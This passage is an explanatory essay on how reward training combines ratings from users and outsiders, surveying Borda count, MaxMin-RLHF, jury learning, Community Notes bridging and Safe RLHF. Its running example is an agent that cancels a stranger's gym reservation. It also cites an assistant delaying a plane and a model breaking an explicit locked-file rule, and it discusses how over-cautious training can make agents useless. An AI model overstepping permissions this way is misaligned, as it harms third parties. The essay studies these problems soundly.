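However, representation was easy to distort. In almost 6,000 discussions between agents representing invented people, an agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Its influence also depended on the underlying model. If Bird's agent argued against a simulated stranger, the result might depend on which had the pushier instructions. In the human experiment, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

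The larger difficulty is that these representatives had interviewed the people they spoke for. Nobody would have interviewed the stranger on Bird's waitlist, so a model would have to guess what that person wanted. It might simulate someone who accepts any polite explanation and so would raise no objection to what an overeager agent did. When Anthis and colleagues had agents draft policies in open-ended discussions, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round.

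A simulated stranger who objects too readily could cause a different problem by making the agent too cautious to be useful. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 actions harm an outsider, and the simulated stranger objects to 90% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones. That would produce 18 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones. If the agent were trained to avoid all 116, users might have good reason to switch to a less cautious one.

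Developers could measure both kinds of error by comparing the simulation with real people. For example, they could interview a few hundred gym members about waitlists, use some of the interviews to build simulated representatives, and test whether these predict how the remaining members react when an agent takes their place in a paid session. The simulation could then rate the millions of sessions that no panel will read, while real outsiders check a random sample of its ratings.

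## Can ratings be combined so that harm to outsiders counts?

Ratings can be combined so that harm to outsiders counts, as long as outsiders, or people standing in for them, have supplied some of the ratings. How much the harm counts depends on the rule a developer uses to combine them. Some rules that sound protective, even one meant to help whoever is worst off, can favour the agent that takes the stranger's place on Andrew Bird's waitlist. Rules that set a limit on harm work better than rules that average the ratings. For clear cases, such as cancelling someone else's reservation, a fixed rule about permission is probably better than any way of combining ratings.

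### What standard training does with disagreement

A reward model receives a request and a response, but no information about who rated the response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model isn't given, such as whether the rater gained or lost a place in the gym class. They proved that when hidden context differs between raters, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a long-established voting rule.

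In a Borda election, voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point from a voter for every rival ranked below. With paired choices, a response's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to an alternative:

BC(a) = average of P(a over b) across the alternatives b

The reward model's scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can learn any set of scores, so real training only approximates this result.

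With just two responses, Borda count is a majority vote. If 80 of 100 raters are users who prefer the crossing and 20 are outsiders who prefer caution, the crossing wins. The margin is the same whether the outsiders would lose a gym class or their homes, because a choice between two responses doesn't show how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need them. The researchers also proved that no method using only comparisons can always identify the response with the higher average benefit, even with unlimited data.

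Borda count can give quite different results from a majority vote when there are more than two responses. Suppose 60% of raters are users and 40% are outsiders, and they compare a crossing, an offer to watch for a cancellation, and a bare refusal. Users rank them in that order, while outsiders rank the offer first, the refusal second, and the crossing last.

| Response | Preferred to the crossing | Preferred to the offer | Preferred to the refusal | Borda count |
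|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Offer to watch | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bare refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The offer wins, although most raters prefer the crossing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists this as a known failing of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Here the failing happens to protect the stranger, but that protection is easily lost. If the developer replaced the bare refusal with a clumsier crossing that users liked second best and outsiders liked least, the original crossing would win by 80% to 40%. Developers therefore influence the result when they choose which responses to compare, even if they never think about voting rules. Users could also change the result by lying. If they all ranked the offer below the refusal, its Borda count would fall to 40% and the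 crossing would win.

An and Du caution that results about elections only partly carry over, since a model can produce countless responses and it changes while developers are still collecting feedback. Borda count is only the default voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) describes how developers can build in others by changing the formula that training minimises, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that some of the work connecting voting rules to RLHF is not yet settled practice.

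*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a formula for how one source of feedback affects everyone's welfare when developers pool ratings and ignore who supplied them. The formula multiplies how far the rater's preference departs from the pooled model's prediction by how strongly people's welfare depends on that kind of request. An enthusiast's unusual willingness to displace strangers could therefore matter a lot more than an unusual taste in formatting, which would have little effect. A developer could use the formula to decide which ratings to examine, but would first need to estimate what outsiders want.

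### One case under four rules

The rule for combining scores matters even when everyone agrees on the scores. In the earlier invented example of blocked tasks, the cautious agent scored 0.3 with users and 1.0 with outsiders, while the boundary-crossing agent scored 0.725 with users and 0.5 with outsiders.

| Rule | Cautious agent | Boundary-crossing agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight users and outsiders equally | 0.65 | 0.61 | Caution |
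| Give outsiders 20% of the weight | 0.44 | 0.68 | Crossing |
| Maximise the lower of the two scores | 0.30 | 0.50 | Crossing |
| Require at least 0.9 for outsiders, then please users | Passes | Fails | Caution |

Most surprisingly, the third rule, usually called max-min, favors the agent that displaces strangers, even though philosophers and economists associate the rule with protecting the vulnerable. Under caution, the worst-off group is the refused users, who score 0.3. Under crossing, outsiders score higher than that because only half of the crossings harm one. Applying the rule to individuals instead of groups would produce a tie, since a disappointed user and a displaced stranger both score 0.

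Max-min gives the opposite answer, caution, if the developer counts changes from what people had before the agent acted. Bird had no place in the class, so a refusal took nothing from him, while the stranger had a reservation to lose. The worst change is then 0 under caution and −0.5 under crossing. The two versions use the same rule but differ in their judgement about who was entitled to the place, which the developer can't get from the scores.

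### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns max-min into a training method. It sorts raters into groups by their choices, without needing to know who they are, and gives each group its own reward model. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its group's choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it repeatedly finds the group that the language model serves worst and trains the language model to serve that group better.

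The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also used these tastes to compare language models with their starting versions. By the smaller group's standards, a model trained with max-min beat its starting version 60% of the time, while a model trained on the unbalanced data with a single reward did so 45% of the time. By the larger group's standards, the rates were 57.5% for max-min and 55.1% for the single reward, so the larger group lost nothing. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences mean little.

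Both groups could gain because their wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment, most simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and a minority wanted them to be short, and the model learned to write short, positive reviews. A full gym class allows no such compromise, because Bird and the stranger want the same place. The method would also need ratings from displaced people before it could identify them as a group, and even then it would help them only when they were worse off than the users.

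### Choosing whose judgement counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate an online comment for toxicity. A developer sets the weights explicitly by choosing the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women. The system draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines them. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median result.

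Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share in a large toxicity dataset, and the juries changed 14% of classifications. Predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives one answer for everyone.

A developer could reserve jury seats for people who have lost something to an agent. In the invented case, a jury of twelve with six outsiders would choose caution by 0.65 to 0.61, but with five outsiders it would choose crossing the boundary by 0.63 to 0.59. Gordon and colleagues built a tool that would reveal this by searching for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. The developer would then at least know that the verdict depended on the choice of jurors. However, the system can only seat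 people like those in its data, so someone would have to collect outsiders' ratings first.

Most developers who want one label per response settle disagreements more crudely, by majority vote or averaging. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a study by Ali, Zhao and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI, tested what these methods discard. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

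| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting, which was barely better than using one person's ratings. Part of the advantage may come from having more training examples, and the unanimity rule discarded most of the data. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per response, as majority voting does. This is probably because an average preserves some of a lone objection. If two raters give a response 1 for toxicity and a third gives it 5, the majority rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2.

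This is good evidence against majority voting when a minority notices a harm that others miss. It is only indirect evidence about agents, because participants rated text and lost nothing as a result. Another AI model scored the results, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Averaging wouldn't have been enough in the gym case either, unless outsiders' ratings had carried nearly half the weight.

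### Requiring agreement across a divide

Another approach is to reward only what people on opposite sides both approve, which researchers call bridging-based ranking. The best-known example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers add corrections or context to posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original method, which predicts each rating as

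rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is regardless of the rater's viewpoint. The algorithm uses past ratings to infer fᵤ and fₙ, the positions of the rater and the note on a line of opinion. When both are on the same side, their product is positive and accounts for much of the approval. The method penalizes μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as fᵤ and fₙ, so it attributes approval to shared opinion where possible. A note appears publicly only if iₙ reaches 0.40, which in practice requires support from both sides.

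Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter (as X was then called), tested the method in surveys. People who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a supermajority of raters, the reduction was 22%. In a later survey of the version they adopted, it was 26%. On the site, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts.

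Independent evidence on the switch is more mixed. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared notes from before and after X dropped its supermajority rule in February 2022. Contributors became less divided into two camps, but the new rule settled the status of fewer notes. Ten outside evaluators gave the later notes higher scores, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

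Bridging can protect only the groups it can distinguish. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reanalysed 213 million ratings and found that contributors differ along at least two lines. One runs from left to right, and the other appears to be trust in institutions. X's system places people on a single line. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second line but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but X's use of a single line also hid the support they had at one end of the second line.

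The same problem would be worse with agents. A left-wing and a right-wing gym-goer may both be delighted to jump a queue, but a developer can learn nothing from their agreement about the person they displaced. People can also be users in one case and outsiders in another, since someone whose agent books a class on Monday may lose a table to another agent on Tuesday. The developer couldn't infer a rater's role from past ratings, so they would have to record it in each case.

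A bridging rule also needs a default for when the two sides disagree. On X the default is to show no note, and only about 11% of notes are published. If a developer required 60% approval from both users and outsiders in the invented case, neither agent would pass. The default the developer had given the agent would then determine whether the stranger kept the place.

### Putting a limit on harm

The floor of 0.9 has a close counterpart in a method called Safe RLHF. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked paid annotators to judge helpfulness and harm separately, so that a response could be the more helpful of two and also the more harmful. They trained a reward model on the judgements of helpfulness and a "cost model" on the judgements of harm. Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit:

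maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where R is the reward, C is the cost, which is positive for harmful responses, and d sets how strict the limit is. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it complies. The penalty for harm therefore adjusts itself and doesn't have to be right from the start.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties. Those that were too high or too low sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjusting multiplier. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm when they judged the two separately, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. That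 is encouraging for agents, because a single approve button combines whether the agent finished the job with the separate question of whether it wronged anybody.

However, the limit applies to the average, so an agent can still cross on some tasks. In the invented case, crossing on every blocked task gives outsiders an average of 0.5, but crossing on one in five gives them 0.9, which meets the floor. An agent trained to please users within that floor would therefore cross on 20% of blocked tasks. If the developer averaged over all tasks and only 5% were blocked, the agent could cross on every blocked task and the outsiders' average would still be 0.975, so the floor would have no effect.

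Later methods enforce the limit in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against harm as it generates a response. Both methods still depend on someone noticing the harm. A cost model trained by people who saw only Bird's new position on the waitlist would score it as harmless.

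### Rules that no rating can outvote

If ratings are averaged, enough user satisfaction can outweigh the loss of a stranger's reservation. A fixed rule would prevent this. The rule might be that an agent may not cancel, change or use something that belongs to another person unless that person, or somebody entitled to decide for them, has agreed. The developer would apply the rule before looking at any ratings and treat every attempt that broke it as a failure. Users' ratings would then only rank the remaining attempts, so the boundary-crossing agent's 0.725 would not be counted.

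Even advocates of loyal AI accept some limits of this kind. In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue that an AI assistant should put its user's interests first, much as a doctor or lawyer does for a client. They discuss an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a user has accidentally arranged dinner with a visiting secretary-general for the same evening as his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife. His assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would share its user's concern for other people. They suggest letting users set how much others' interests count, above a required minimum, and adding hard ethical limits for very sophisticated assistants.

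The hard limits matter more than the minimum weight. In the invented case, a minimum weight of 20% or even 40% would still allow the crossing. Aguirre and colleagues also concede that an assistant that learns its user's values won't restrain a user whose values are bad, whereas a hard limit applies to everybody.

Fixed rules work best for boundaries that the user has no right to lift. Ratings and permissions are a much better guide to how an agent should treat the user's own files, where people reasonably want different things. Rules also need enforcement, because one of the three models in Lim and Neo's locked-file test sometimes broke an explicit one. The most reliable safeguard in Melbourne would have been booking software that let members cancel only their own reservations, because it would have worked regardless of what the agent had learned.

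### Scales, vetoes and excessive caution

Rules that add or compare scores assume that a user's 0.3 and an outsider's 0.5 are on the same scale. The example gave an outsider 1 if nothing bad happened. A developer could just as reasonably score that as a neutral 0.5, which would give outsiders 0.5 under caution and 0.25 under crossing. This would reverse both earlier results without changing what happened to anyone. Equal weighting would favour crossing, by 0.49 to 0.40, and max-min would favour caution, by 0.30 to 0.25.

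A limit on harm can avoid this problem if it counts events. The floor of 0.9 in the example means that at most one blocked task in ten may harm an outsider, and a developer can check that without asking how bad a lost gym class feels. Someone must still decide what counts as harm and whether exposing a medical record is worse than losing a reservation. Those judgements are hard, but people can debate them openly.

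Giving outsiders more power also empowers those who object for bad reasons. A shop might complain that an agent found its customer a lower price, and a gym member who books every class but never attends might complain about losing a place under a fair new rule. A strict floor on outsiders' satisfaction would let such people veto ordinary competition. Organised groups could make this worse. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups manipulated which Community Notes appeared.

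A rule about permission works better here because it depends on whether the agent took something that belonged to the outsider. The shop never owned its customer's business, so its complaint would fail. But incumbents often write the rules. A website might ban all agents to protect its advertising revenue, and many people would think the ban unfair. That is a good reason to let someone other than the website review such bans, but not to let an agent ignore them whenever its user would be pleased.

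Too much caution can also make a reward model worse at judging helpfulness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model only on judgements of harmlessness and tested it on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. It scored the harmful response higher only 3.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answers to ordinary requests. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The researchers reduced this to 13% by having a reward model estimate a range of scores for each response and using the bottom of that range. With this method, accuracy at identifying the more helpful answers to ordinary requests was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

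The same idea could help with agents. Judging each response by the bottom of its range of scores would heavily penalize one that users love and outsiders hate, while barely affecting one that everyone finds acceptable. But the method can detect only disagreements that appear in the ratings, so a boundary crossing rated only by users might look uncontroversial.

### Crossings that most people would accept

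Some crossings are harmless or even admirable, and a rigid rule would forbid them. Aguirre and colleagues imagine a passenger rushing to hospital in a self-driving car who asks it to go five miles an hour over the speed limit. The car might remind the passenger that speeding is illegal and let them accept responsibility. Most people would probably agree with that. Accepting responsibility works well for a speeding fine, which the passenger can pay, but much less well for the risk to a pedestrian, who hasn't agreed to it.

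Many everyday cases don't need an exception, because the agent can ask the person affected. A booking system could let Bird's agent offer to swap places with the member in first place, perhaps with a free class in return. If the member agreed, moving Bird up would no longer cross that member's boundaries, though anyone else who lost a position would also need to agree. Asking takes longer than cancelling the reservation, and the member might refuse.

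Developers would need to write exceptions for emergencies in advance, because there is no time to ask during one. A developer could ask people to rate a type of crossing without knowing whether they would be the user or the outsider, and add an exception if nearly all of them accepted it. The exception would apply to every user's agent, and people could withdraw it if it turned out badly. A driver's approval after one successful emergency drive to hospital shouldn't be enough to create an exception, because self-interest and outcome bias can affect it as they can any other user's rating.
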